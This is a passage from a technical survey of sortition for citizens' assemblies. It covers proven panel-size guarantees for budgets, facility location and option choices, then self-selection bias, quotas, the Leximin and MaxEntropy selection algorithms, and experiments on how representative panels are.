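Most of the increase comes from the method of proof. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative curves, which can't exceed the largest gap between them. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds this gap with the same formula that Hoeffding's inequality uses for the error of an average. With independent draws, 355 people are therefore enough for the whole distributions of all 30 features. A lottery that never seats anyone twice needs at most one more person in a country of four million, because a sample of this size would rarely include a repeat. The longer proof is still useful because its second step also covers features whose values are points on a map, where there are no cumulative curves to compare.

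Brustle and colleagues prove that Hoeffding's comparison, which favours lotteries without repeats, also holds for the expected Wasserstein distance. It doesn't always hold for the probability that the distance stays within a given threshold. In the example with five people, the distance is 0.2 or less with probability 36 percent if the lottery can draw the same person twice, but only 30 percent if it can't.

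### Dividing a budget

In participatory budgeting, residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. Brustle and colleagues consider m projects, each with a funding level between 0 and 1, and a limit on the total. They assume that more money for a project never raises anybody's cost, and that if the funding levels change by a total of s, nobody's cost changes by more than s.

There are infinitely many possible budgets, and so infinitely many features. But similar budgets have similar costs, so we can use a finite grid, much as 99 ages were enough to cover every age threshold. With five projects and funding levels in steps of a thousandth, the grid has 1,001⁵ budgets, or about 10¹⁵. Rounding a budget to the nearest grid point changes its levels by a total of at most 0.0025, which shifts the panel's average cost and the population's by at most 0.0025 each. A panel that is within 0.095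 on every budget in the grid is therefore within 0.1 on every budget. By the union bound, 2,119 people are enough for this, and the panel's best budget then has an excess cost of at most 0.2. For ten projects and a grid twice as fine, 4,416 people are enough.

In general, the grid needs on the order of (1/ε)^m budgets. The logarithm of that number is m log(1/ε), so the panel size is of order m log(1/ε)/ε².

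No rule for turning the panel's preferences into a budget can do much better. Brustle and colleagues prove that, for some populations, an expected excess cost of ε requires a panel of order m/ε². They call these populations camouflaged because each looks almost uniform. Suppose ten projects come in five pairs, and the money covers five projects in full. A different fifth of the population cares about each pair, and within that fifth, 60 percent want only one of the projects and 40 percent want only the other. The best budget funds the more popular project in each pair, so finding it requires learning from the panel which project that is in all five pairs.

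A panel of 100 has about 20 members who care about any given pair, and their majority favors the wrong project about 19 percent of the time. The number of members needed per pair to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of that lead, which gives the formula m/ε².

In this example, however, funding the wrong project in 19 percent of pairs raises the average cost by only 0.037, from 0.4 to about 0.44, because the two projects in each pair are almost equally popular. For a panel of 100 and ten projects, the upper bound rules out nothing, so the theorems show only that the worst-case increase is between 0.037 and 1.

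The guarantee also has to be additive. Brustle and colleagues show that no panel size can keep the expected cost within, say, twice the lowest possible cost. In their proof, everybody except one person is content with the same modest budget, and some budget satisfies everyone at a total cost of zero. A panel that misses this person doesn't know which project to favour. If it chooses wrongly, the cost is above zero and therefore exceeds any multiple of the optimum.

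### A budget that is fair to subgroups

The budget with the lowest average cost can leave a minority with nothing. Suppose a town can fund one project in full. Seventy percent of its residents care only about roads and 30 percent only about a swimming pool, and each person's cost is 1 minus the funding level of their project. The average cost is lowest, at 0.3, when all the money goes to roads.

Economists call a budget fair in a stronger sense if it is in the core, meaning that no group could spend its proportional share of the money in a way that leaves every member better off. The roads budget is not in the core, because the 30 percent could use 30 percent of the money to fund the pool to a level of 0.3. Giving 70 percent to roads and 30 percent to the pool is in the core, but it raises the average cost to 0.42. If people's costs meet mild conditions on their shape, at least one budget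 is in the core.

If the panel is large enough, a budget in the core for the panel is likely to be approximately in the core for the town. Any coalition that wants to replace budget x with budget y consists of people who prefer y to x, so for each pair of budgets it is enough to get the share of people who prefer y about right. The panel therefore doesn't have to represent every possible group, which a random sample can't do. Using pairs instead of single budgets squares the number of features on the grid, which only doubles its logarithm. The required panel size is of order (m log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε².

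The panel's budget is then approximately in the core for the population, meaning that a coalition has a valid complaint only if its share of the population exceeds the share of the money it asks for by at least ε and every member would gain by more than ε. At ε = 0.05, a group making up 4 percent of the population has no protection. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) describes a related result on choosing several representatives or sites at once. The sample size grows in proportion to the number chosen, up to logarithmic factors, and each group again needs an extra ε of the population before it has a claim.

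### Where to put one hospital, or several

In the facility location problem, people live at points on a map and judge a site by its distance from home. The map can also be a space of political positions. Let OPT be the population's average distance to the best site, and suppose the panel chooses the site with the lowest average distance to its own members.

A panel rarely chooses a site very far from the best one, and a single feature explains why. Suppose the panel prefers a site that is T × OPT away from the best one. Anybody who lives near one of the two sites lives far from the other. By the triangle inequality, the panel members must live at least (T/2) × OPT from the best site on average, compared with OPT for the whole population. The panel is therefore off by a factor of T/2 on the feature "distance from the best site". That site was fixed before the draw, so Hoeffding's inequality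 for one feature applies, even though the panel can choose among infinitely many sites. Brustle and colleagues cut off large distances at T × OPT and use the sharpest form of the inequality to get

k = 2 ln(1/δ)/ln(T²/(4(T − 1)))

| Panel size | Largest distance between the panel's site and the best site (95 percent probability) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 5.4 × OPT |
| 21 | 4 × OPT |
| 51 | 3 × OPT |
| 100 | 2.7 × OPT |
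| 147 | 2.5 × OPT |

The first row gives the size of a traditional jury, which King Morgan of Gla-Morgan in Wales is said to have chosen in 725 to match the number of apostles. The formula requires T to be greater than 2, and a larger panel can't remove this limit. For every panel size, there is a population in which the panel's site is at least 2 × OPT from the best one with probability at least one quarter.

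Making the average distance nearly optimal takes far more people. A panel of order t log(1/ε)/ε² brings the expected average distance within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest possible, where t is the dimension of the space (2 for an ordinary map). For some spaces, no panel much smaller than t/ε² is enough.

Matching averages is no longer enough if the panel can choose several sites and people travel to the nearest one. A town with half its residents at each end of a road has the same average location as a town with everyone in the middle, but it needs its clinics in different places. The Wasserstein distance handles this case. Moving the residents by an average distance of W changes their average distance to the nearest clinic by at most W, for any number and placement of clinics. The expected excess cost is therefore at most the expected Wasserstein distance, which for a panel of k people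 and a road of length 1 is at most 1/(2√k). On a road of 100 kilometres, a panel of 100 choosing any number of sites would do worse than the best choice by at most 5 kilometres on average.

### A finite list of options

*Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) studied the case with a finite list of m options, where people and options are points in the same space and a person's cost for an option is the distance between them. A method's distortion is the expected total cost of the panel's choice divided by the total cost of the best option, in the worst case. A uniform lottery achieves a distortion of 1 + ε with a panel size of order ln(m/ε)/ε². Brustle and colleagues later extended the question to infinitely many options, to costs that aren't distances, and to panels that only come close to their own best choice.

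The proof by Caragiannis and colleagues gives explicit constants. With 30 options, a panel of 105 people keeps the expected cost to at most twice the lowest possible. Reducing the excess to 10 percent takes about 13,300 people. This standard is demanding because the excess is measured relative to the lowest possible cost, which may be small. Even a small panel is very unlikely to make a terrible choice. For the panel to pick an option with at least 73 times the cost of the best one, a third of its members would have to be unusually far from the best option, and at most one person in 18 in the population is that far away. For a panel of 99, the chance of this is less than one in a billion for each such option.

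A nearly matching lower bound also holds for every selection method, even one that uses everyone's location. Its constants are too small for planning, and it applies once there are about ten million options, so it only confirms how panel size must grow.

If the number of options is unlimited and the space can have any shape, no panel much smaller than the population can do better than a factor of 3. The proof creates a separate option for every possible panel. This option is slightly closer to the panel's members than the best overall option is, but three times as far from everybody else. Each panel then chooses its own option, which plays the same role as the feature "belongs to this sample". Any lottery that gives everybody the same chance of a seat achieves a factor of 3, even with one seat. A method that doesn't use chance can't do much better than a factor of 5 unless the panel is a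 sizeable part of the population.

### What the theorems promise a panel of 100

The table collects the guarantees for an assembly of the usual size, assuming that everybody drawn takes part. Costs run from 0 to 1.

| Decision | Guarantee for a panel of 100 |
|---|---|
| One of 2 plans | Excess cost at most 0.24 |
| One of 30 plans | Excess cost at most 0.36 |
| A budget for 5 projects | Excess cost at most 0.77 |
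| One site on any map | At most 2.7 × OPT from the best site |
| Any number of sites along a road | Expected excess distance at most 5 percent of the road's length |

The first four rows hold with 95 percent probability. The first two follow from the comparison with x*, and the third also uses a grid of budgets.

On this evidence, a panel of 100 can be trusted with a yes/no question on which the country isn't closely divided, or with a choice along a single dimension. For a budget, the guarantee for a panel of that size is very weak. The panel might still choose a good budget, since the loss in the worst examples anyone has constructed is far below the 0.77 bound. But an organiser who wants a useful proven guarantee for a budget needs a panel of thousands.

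### Representation as closeness between people

All these results start from a set of options. *Is Sortition Both Representative and Fair?* (Ebadian, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) instead defines representation using only a distance between any two people, which measures how poorly one would represent the other. The definition needs neither options nor a list of features to match, though organisers could calculate this distance from recorded features, for instance by counting how many differ between the two people.

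A person's cost for a panel is their distance from its q-th closest member, where q is the number of similar people they want on it. Ebadian and Micha (2024), in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, explain this choice with the example of a person aged 40. One panel has members aged 40, 40, 20 and 60, and another has members aged 30, 30, 50 and 50. The average distance is ten years for both panels, but with q = 2 the person's cost is zero for the first and ten years for the second.

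Ebadian and colleagues add up these costs over the population and compare a random panel with the best possible one. How the two compare depends on whether q is more than half the panel's size.

Uniform selection does well when q is more than half the panel size. For a panel of 100 and q = 51, its expected total cost is at most four times the lowest possible. Any two people's 51 closest panel members must include someone in common, so the distance between the two people is at most the sum of their costs. This holds for every panel, including the best one, so no panel can have a low total cost if people are far apart.

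If q is at most half the panel size, the expected cost of uniform selection, or of any other method that gives everybody an equal chance, can be infinitely many times that of the best panel. Suppose 60 percent of the population are identical to one another, the other 40 percent are also identical to one another, and the two groups are far apart. With q = 50, a panel of 100 with 50 members from each group has a total cost of zero. A lottery with equal chances gives the smaller group 40 seats on average, so it sometimes gives them fewer than 50, and its expected cost is above zero.

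This result reflects the measure as much as the lottery. In the example, the panel that is best by this measure gives half the seats to 40 percent of the people, and it would also give half to a group of 1 percent. On data from a US census survey and a British social survey, uniform selection usually had less than twice the total cost of a nearly optimal panel, even for small q.

Ebadian and Micha replace the total cost with a version of the core. A group is entitled to a share of the seats equal to its share of the population. A panel is in the core if no group could use its seats to choose a smaller panel that is closer to every member of the group. Since a panel in the core doesn't always exist, they allow an approximation factor. A group then has a complaint only if its smaller panel would reduce every member's distance by more than that factor.

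Uniform selection fails this test for some of the panels it could draw. In one example, a small group of n/k people is at one point and everybody else is at another. The lottery could give every seat to the small group, and the others would then have an unlimited complaint. For a panel of 100, the small group is 1 percent of the population, and the chance of this is about 1 in 10²⁰⁰. On average over all draws, uniform selection is in the core up to a factor of 4, and no method that gives everyone an equal chance of selection can guarantee a factor below 2.

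Less extreme failures are common on small panels. In the US data, 8.3 percent of people had the same values on all five features that Ebadian and Micha used, which entitles them to three seats on a panel of 40. For q = 3, the random panel left some group with an unlimited complaint in 36 percent of trials, close to the 34 percent chance that a random panel of 40 has fewer than three members from a group of that size. For q = 1, where 2.5 percent of the population is enough to claim a seat, this happened in 84 percent of trials. The British data had no such failures. They have about 250 features, so hardly any two people have the same values on all of them.

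Uniform convergence gives a sample size at which random selection is likely to work for everybody at once. Each person has a nearest 10 percent of the population, a nearest 11 percent, and so on. A population of n people has at most n² such neighbourhoods, whatever the distance measure. For four million people, the union bound shows that a random sample of 6,680 is enough to ensure, with 95 percent probability, that no neighbourhood falls short of its share by more than 5 points. Everybody's nearest 10 percent then makes up at least 5 percent of the sample. For a panel of 100, the same bound allows a shortfall of 41 points.

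Small panels can do better if the organisers know the distances between people. A method called Fair Greedy Capture draws a circle around every person and grows all the circles at the same speed. When a circle contains n/k people, the method draws one of them at random for the panel, sets the whole group aside, and continues until all the seats are filled. Everybody still has a k/n chance of being selected, and the groups act as strata of people who are close to one another. Ebadian and Micha prove that every panel the method can draw is in the core up to a factor of 6, for all q at once. Caragiannis and colleagues show that, with at least three seats, no panel it draws chooses an option whose total distance from the population is more than 127 times that of the best option. Under uniform selection, that ratio could reach almost 40,000 for the unluckiest panel of 100 in a country of four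 million.

These guarantees are only as good as the distance they use. An all-male panel can be in the core of a population that is half women if the distance gives sex little weight compared with other features. Kalaycı and Micha extend the method to permanent assemblies. They can keep the approximation factor constant for the combined members of all panels so far. If each panel must also be representative, their factor grows exponentially with the number of panels.

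### Whether panels decide well

The theorems on decisions assume that a panel finds the option with the lowest total cost for its members, or comes within known limits of it. Brustle and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, members may run out of time or misstate their preferences. No rule for placing a facility can both remove the incentive to lie and always find the best site. Second, members may reject the option with the lowest total cost because it is unfair to some of them. The terms ρ and τ allow for such shortfalls, but nobody has measured them for a real assembly.

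The lowest total cost is also only one standard for a good decision. Another, which Caragiannis and colleagues mention, is to choose the option that a majority prefers to each of the others. Matching features works for this too. Thirty options form 435 pairs, and each pair gives one feature, "prefers the first to the second". A panel of 489 people is enough to match the population's share for all 435 features within 10 percentage points.

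Many assemblies don't choose from a list. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that panels often deliberate on questions that a single vote can't settle. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), assemblies often forward only recommendations that more than 75 percent of members support. If an assembly has 100 members whose opinions were settled before the draw, a proposal that 80 percent of the country supports would miss that threshold in about 13 percent of draws, and one with 70 percent support would pass in about 11 percent.

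A deeper problem is that deliberation changes opinions. Under Fishkin's standard, the relevant feature is the cost a person would assign to an option after deliberating, and Hoeffding's inequality requires this cost to be a fixed property of the person. If a member's final view depends on who else is in the group, one persuasive speaker can move the whole panel, and 100 members no longer provide 100 independent samples. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025) studies a design that relies less on any one group. Many groups, each of order 1/ε people, deliberate separately, and the total number of participants is still of order log m/ε² for m options.

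Deliberation may also make a panel's decision better than the population's. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that members of a small group have more reason to inform themselves than voters in a large electorate. It also warns that a small group's competence depends on who happens to be drawn, and that the people with the most expertise may be the least willing to give up their time. The theorems can't capture a gain in knowledge, because they concern only how well the panel reproduces the population's own costs.

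Ireland is a rare case in which the whole population voted on a panel's recommendation. Its Citizens' Assembly recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. The panel and the voters agreed, but the theorems require the smallest panel when there is only one yes/no question.

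## Volunteers, quotas and omitted features in citizens' assemblies

The guarantees for panels assume that everyone the lottery picks takes part. In practice, nearly everyone refuses, so organisers invite thousands of people at random and choose the panel from the few who accept. Quotas can restore the balance on features the organisers list, but a feature that nobody lists can stay unbalanced however many people they invite.

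### How many people accept

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, put typical acceptance rates at 2 to 5 percent. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, analysed the July 2024 version of the OECD's database of assemblies. About half of the entries gave no acceptance rate. Among the 343 that did, the median was 4 percent, nine in ten were below 11 percent, and only four were above 40 percent.

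Organisers also count acceptances differently. In 2017 the UK's Citizens' Assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool of volunteers. Its acceptance rate was 55 percent if everyone who expressed interest is counted, or 23 percent if only those who agreed to enter the pool are.

Some people who agree to attend an assembly don't turn up. Germann (2025), in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, reports that 3 percent of invitees to Belgium's G1000 assembly agreed to attend, and 70 percent of those selected turned up. For the Dutch Civic Forum, the figures were 8 and 52 percent. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, point out that last-minute dropouts can cause a panel that had met all its quotas to miss some of them. Their method picks a panel that should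 stay close to its quotas even under the worst pattern of dropouts consistent with rough estimates of who will drop out.

In the UK and the US, organisers invite random households from postal lists, which under-represent rural areas and households that don't speak English, among others (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, 2025). In Germany, each municipality keeps its own register. The organisers of an assembly on nutrition there wanted to send 20,000 letters to at most 80 municipalities while giving every resident the same chance of an invitation. Gölz and colleagues give algorithms that meet such conditions.

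If people accepted or refused for reasons unrelated to a feature, the volunteers would still be a random sample with respect to that feature. But Spada and Peixoto cite a study by Vincent Jacquet, who found that people declined because they wanted to concentrate on private life, doubted their own abilities, avoided public meetings, had scheduling conflicts, felt alienated from politics or expected the assembly to change nothing.

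### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact expression for the resulting error. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts from an indicator R that is 1 for everyone who takes part and 0 for everyone else. Let ρ be the correlation between R and a feature across the whole population, and let σ be the feature's standard deviation in the population. If k people out of n take part, then

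sample average − population average = ρ × √((n − k)/k) × σ

The identity follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance of R and the feature is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Only participants contribute to the product, so its average is k/n times the sample average. The average of R is k/n, so the covariance is k/n times the sample average minus k/n times the population average. The standard deviation of R is √((k/n)(1 − k/n)). Dividing the covariance by this and by the feature's standard deviation gives ρ, and rearranging gives the identity.

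*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty, and notes that the identity holds for any sample, random or not. The identity also covers the feature "belongs to this sample", for which ρ is 1 and the gap is 1 − k/n, as before.

In a lottery, ρ averages zero and is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.001 for a population of a million. For volunteers it can be larger. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) reports a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump in 2016 and appearing in the surveys Meng analysed.

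Even a correlation of 0.005 between taking part and belonging to a group can produce a large error. Suppose 2,000 people from a population of a million take part, and the group makes up half the population, so that σ is 0.5. Then √(998,000/2,000) is 22.3, and the error is 0.005 × 22.3 × 0.5, or 5.6 percentage points. The group makes up 55.6 percent of the volunteers. An error of this size is typical of a random sample of 80 people. In the 2016 example, a combined sample of more than two million people was about as accurate as a random sample of 400, which Meng describes as a 99.98 percent reduction in sample size.

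In the identity, √((n − k)/k) falls as k grows, so more participants would reduce the error if ρ stayed the same, but in a mailing ρ rises as more letters are sent. Suppose the organisers got their 2,000 volunteers by writing to 50,000 people, and 4.45 percent of the group accepted, compared with 3.55 percent of everybody else. If they write to 100,000 people and the two rates don't change, they get 4,000 volunteers, of whom 55.6 percent again belong to the group. ρ has risen from 0.005 to about 0.007, which exactly offsets the larger sample. Writing to all million people would give 40,000 volunteers with the same error, so the organisers can reduce it only by changing who accepts.

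A larger sample of volunteers can be more misleading. With 2,000 volunteers, the usual 95 percent confidence interval is 55.6 percent plus or minus about 2.2 points. With 4,000, the margin shrinks to about 1.5 points. Neither interval includes the true value of 50 percent, but the narrower one looks more trustworthy. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Weighting the answers to match known features doesn't always help. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines a poll on the 2024 US presidential election whose organisers matched and weighted their sample on such features.

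For a small panel, the bias matters about as much as chance. If the organisers draw 100 members at random from the 2,000 volunteers, the group's share has a standard deviation of 5 points around 55.6 percent. Together, bias and chance give a typical error of 7.5 points, as large as for a truly random panel of 44.

### Quotas, and why a valid panel is hard to find

Organisers who know their pool is skewed correct for this with quotas. A panel of 40 might need 19 to 21 women, with similar limits for each age band, region and level of education. Quotas are more flexible than stratification because the groups can overlap.

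Flexibility makes the selection harder. Flanigan and colleagues prove that deciding whether any panel meets a set of quotas is NP-hard, so a fast method for every such problem would also give fast methods for thousands of others that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof starts from exact cover, a problem already known to be hard. In exact cover, one is given a collection of three-element sets and must decide whether some of them can be chosen so that every element appears exactly once.

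The puzzle becomes a panel problem if each set is a volunteer and each element is a feature. A volunteer has the three features in their set, and each quota requires exactly one panel member with a given feature. For example, with six features and two seats, the four volunteers might have the features 1-2-3, 1-4-5, 2-4-6 and 4-5-6. The only pair that meets the quotas is 1-2-3 and 4-5-6. A method that first seats 1-4-5 can't finish, because no volunteer has the remaining features, 2-3-6. With hundreds of features, there may be no better way to find such dead ends than to keep seating volunteers until no one left fits.

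Finding a valid panel is much easier for real assemblies than in the worst case. They have four to eight quota categories, and integer programming solvers (which optimise over whole-number choices) find one quickly. If no valid panel exists, the software reports this and suggests the smallest loosening of the quotas that would allow one.

### How Leximin equalises the chances

Quotas don't fully determine who gets the seats. Older methods added members one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to cause a quota violation later, without controlling each volunteer's chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues illustrate the problem with five volunteers and three seats. Alice and Ciara are young women, Dan is a young man, Bob is an older man and Ella is an older woman. The panel must have two young members and one older member, including at least one man and one woman.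 Five panels qualify. The table gives each panel's chance of selection under Legacy, an older method that the UK's Sortition Foundation used, and under Leximin, the method of Flanigan and colleagues.

| Panel | Legacy | Leximin |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Ciara | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Alice, Bob, Dan | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Bob, Ciara, Dan | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Alice, Dan, Ella | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Ciara, Dan, Ella | 1/6 | 1/4 |

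Adding up the rows gives each person's chance of selection. Under Legacy, Ella's chance is one third and Dan's is five sixths. Under Leximin, Bob and Ella each have a chance of one half, and the others two thirds. The chances cannot all be equal, at three fifths each, because the panel must include exactly one of the two older people, so their chances must add up to 1.

Leximin makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Computing this directly would mean listing every valid panel, and there are usually far too many. But a theorem of Carathéodory shows that a short list is enough. With a pool of N volunteers, some list of at most N + 1 panels can produce the fairest possible chances. Leximin finds such a list by a technique called column generation:

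1. Start with a few valid panels and find the fairest lottery over them.
2. Use integer programming to find the valid panel that would improve fairness most if added.
3. Add it and repeat. When the best candidate is already on the list, no fairer lottery exists.

The organisers then draw one panel from the final lottery. For an assembly in Michigan, they turned the lottery into 1,000 numbered panels and drew three digits in public. A volunteer on 47 of the panels could see that their chance of selection was 4.7 percent.

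On data from ten assemblies, Legacy gave at least one volunteer a close to zero chance of selection in nine of them. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4 percent. The lowest chance any of them had was 2.6 percent under Leximin and at most 0.03 percent under Legacy. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance under Leximin was between 26 and 65 percent of the average. In the median assembly, Legacy gave 46 percent of the pool a lower chance than Leximin gave anyone. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used Leximin to select more than 40 panels.

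Leximin equalises chances within the pool of volunteers, not across the population. If volunteers from two groups have the same chance of a seat but one group accepts invitations half as often, its members have half the chance of a seat when the letters go out. In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) proposed selecting each volunteer with a chance proportional to 1/qᵢ, where qᵢ is the probability that person i accepts an invitation. Members of the group in the mailing example would get a weight of 1/0.0445 and non-members 1/0.0355, and each half of the population would get half the seats on average.

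Nobody observes qᵢ, so it is estimated by comparing the volunteers' features with survey data on the whole population. The correction therefore works only for differences that the recorded features reveal, and it also needs everybody to have some chance of accepting. The 2021 paper adds that such estimates raise concerns about bias and transparency, since a volunteer's chance of a seat would depend on a statistical guess about people like them.

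### A test with quotas held out

Quotas constrain a panel's makeup on the features they cover. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) tested what happens to other features, using 86 real selection problems, mainly from organisations in the UK, Canada and Australia. For each assembly, they removed each category of quotas in turn, such as age, ran the selection without it, and calculated how often the resulting panel still met the removed quotas.

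They compared column generation with MaxEntropy, a method that makes every valid panel equally likely. A simple way to do this is to draw the right number of volunteers at random and start again if they don't meet the quotas, but that would take far too long in practice. Their algorithm instead counts the panels that meet some of the quotas, draws uniformly from those, and uses trial and error only for the remaining quotas. It worked for 78 of the 86 problems, and the eight failures all had at least eight features.

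For many combinations of assembly and category, column generation had a probability of exactly zero of meeting the removed quotas, because none of the panels on its list had the right composition. Under MaxEntropy, the probability can't be zero, because every valid panel has some chance of being drawn. At least one valid panel also meets the removed quotas, since the organisers' full set of quotas was feasible. The probability can still be tiny, and in some cases no such panel turned up in 100,000 draws.

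The problem is the short list of panels. A pool of 300 people needs a list of at most 301 panels, out of an enormous number of valid ones. Even if individual chances are as equal as possible, all the listed panels may misrepresent the same feature if it has no quota. De Azevedo and Gölz checked this explanation with a variant of their method that aims for the same individual chances as Leximin but spreads them over as many panels as possible. It met the removed quotas more often than column generation did. The comparison is imperfect because their runs had time limits and didn't always match Leximin's chances exactly. On 39 assemblies, the variant also gave panels with about 10 percent more distinct combinations of features.

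The tradeoff is that MaxEntropy gives people less equal chances than Leximin does. Over the 47 assemblies where all the methods finished, the median of the lowest individual chance was 0.8 percent for MaxEntropy, 5.2 percent for Leximin and 0.1 percent for Legacy.

The test covers only the selection of the panel from the pool of volunteers. If hardly any young people volunteer and nobody sets a quota for age, a panel drawn uniformly from the valid panels will usually have too few young people as well.

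### A test with climate concern

In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether quotas on some features indirectly make panels more representative on another. They treated 1,151 respondents to a UK survey as the population and drew 250 panels of 40 people under each of four selection rules. For each panel, they compared the shares of people at four levels of climate concern with the shares in the population. They measured the difference as half the sum of the absolute gaps, which equals the panel's largest error on any group formed by combining levels.

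| Quotas on | Average error on climate concern |
|---|---|
| Nothing (uniform random draw) | 0.094 |
| Seven demographic features | 0.095 |
| Demographics and party | 0.091 |
| Demographics, party and climate concern | 0.035 |

The seven demographic quotas (gender, age, type of area, ethnicity, disability, education and region) did not reduce the error for climate concern. Adding a quota for the party people support reduced it by only about 3 percent, even though party and climate concern are related. Stratification theory predicts a reduction of about this size. Kalayci and colleagues measured the strength of the relation with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, and found a value of 0.261. Its square, about 0.07, is roughly the fraction of the variation in climate concern that party explains. Stratifying by party removes that fraction of the variance, which lowers the standard deviation,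 and so the error, by about 3.5 percent. To halve the error, party would have to explain three quarters of the variation.

Nobody could refuse in this experiment, because the respondents were both the population and the pool. The errors therefore come only from sampling a panel of 40, and self-selection would add further error. The exact figures depend on this pool, although the pattern held with other panel sizes and quota tolerances.

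If proxies work this badly, organisers have to decide which features need their own quotas. The same researchers showed respondents pairs of imaginary assembly members and asked which one would represent them better. For a general assembly, a difference in party from the respondent reduced a candidate's chances more than any other difference. For an assembly on climate change, climate concern counted most when the profiles left out party, and party counted most when they showed both. Both mattered more than any demographic feature, but many assemblies set quotas only on demographics.

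These answers are also relevant to theories that define representation by a distance between people. A single distance with one weight for each feature, learned from some respondents, correctly predicted 73 percent of other respondents' choices for the general assembly and 76 percent for the climate assembly. Letting the weights vary by respondent raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points. So a shared distance is a fair approximation, but about a quarter of the choices don't fit it.

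### The case against claiming representativeness

Spada and Peixoto support citizens' assemblies but think organisers should stop justifying them as representative of the population. One reason is that panels are small. The median panel in the OECD database has 40 members, while the political scientist Robert Dahl, who first proposed such bodies, suggested about a thousand. Another is that members' views stop being independent once they deliberate, so organisers would have to convene several separate panels on the same question and combine their results to estimate what the whole country would decide after deliberating.

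Money could solve both of those problems, at least for simple questions, but refusal is harder to fix. Suppose half the population enjoys public meetings, and 7 percent of that half accept an invitation, compared with 1 percent of the other half. The overall rate is the familiar 4 percent, but 87.5 percent of the volunteers enjoy meetings. Quotas on sex, age and region don't change this if enjoying meetings is unrelated to them. Now suppose 90 percent of those who enjoy meetings support a proposal, and 10 percent of the others do. Then 50 percent of the population supports it, compared with 80 percent of the volunteers.

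Several practical guides recommend that an assembly adopt only proposals with about 80 percent support. Some defenders argue that such a proposal would have a majority in the country even if the panel were off by 30 points. In the example, the panel is off by exactly 30 points and the country is evenly split, so the proposal has no majority. Spada and Peixoto also object that the missing people might have brought an argument that would have changed the other members' minds, and a high threshold at the end can't replace it. They expect such thresholds to favour the status quo, because proposals for radical change rarely attract 80 percent.

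Nobody knows whether real assemblies suffer a bias of this size. It would require two groups that differ greatly in both acceptance rate and opinion. With the acceptance rates of 4.45 and 3.55 percent from the mailing example, the same split in opinion would move support by only 4.5 points. Spada and Peixoto infer a probable bias from the low acceptance rates and the reasons people give for refusing, but they don't measure its effect on any assembly's decision. The evidence of skew on recorded features is better. Germann cites studies in which assemblies deviated from the population by 5 to 20 points, and one that found the Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 skewed towards the middle and upper classes and the highly educated.

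Defenders also argue that acceptance rates will rise as assemblies become permanent, better paid and more influential, and cite rates above 10 percent in Ireland and Belgium. Spada and Peixoto reply that the latest OECD figures are 10 and 7.5 percent for two Irish assemblies and 3 percent for a Belgian one. Georgia reached 44 percent and Bologna 17.5 percent with almost no previous experience of assemblies. Compulsory service might not solve the problem either, since American juries still over-represent white, older and more educated people.

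The most modest defence of assemblies is that they are more inclusive than open meetings, which attract the same few people every time. Spada and Peixoto agree that a typical assembly is more diverse, but note that its organisers spend far more on recruitment. They know of only one study that compared random with open invitations to otherwise similar events, and it found little difference in who came.

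### How the public reacts

In late 2022, Germann tested whether skewed panels damage an assembly's standing by having 1,308 people in Ireland read about a fictitious decision on whether to introduce a universal basic income. In one version, parliament decided alone. In the others, an assembly first made a recommendation, and the text said that its members either mirrored the population, included too many university graduates, or included too many people who disagreed with the respondent on the policy. The excess was either 5 or 20 percentage points. Parliament, and the assembly where there was one, always decided against the respondent's preference, because people who get what they want rarely question the procedure.

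The table shows how much each kind of assembly raised two ratings compared with a decision by parliament alone. An increase of 0.17 is about 60 percent of a standard deviation.

| Assembly | Fairness of the procedure | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 5 points too many opponents | +0.08 | +0.08 |
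| 20 points too many graduates | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 20 points too many opponents | −0.01 | −0.01 |

A small bias removed at least half of the benefit, and a large bias in opinions removed all of it. Even graduates didn't favour the assemblies that had too many graduates.

Almost no panel would meet this standard. Even if nobody refused, a random panel of 100 would often miss a single feature by more than 5 points, and it would nearly always miss at least one feature on a long list by that much. Participants in the experiment were told the exact size of the bias, whereas the Irish media gave little attention to the real skews in the country's assembly. An assembly may therefore keep its good reputation mainly because few people check. Germann recommends larger panels, better pay and quotas on members' initial views about the policy, which organisers rarely set. Kalayci and colleagues' results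 support such quotas, since only a direct quota on climate concern made the panels match the population. These quotas work only if the question is known before the draw.

### Diversity as the aim

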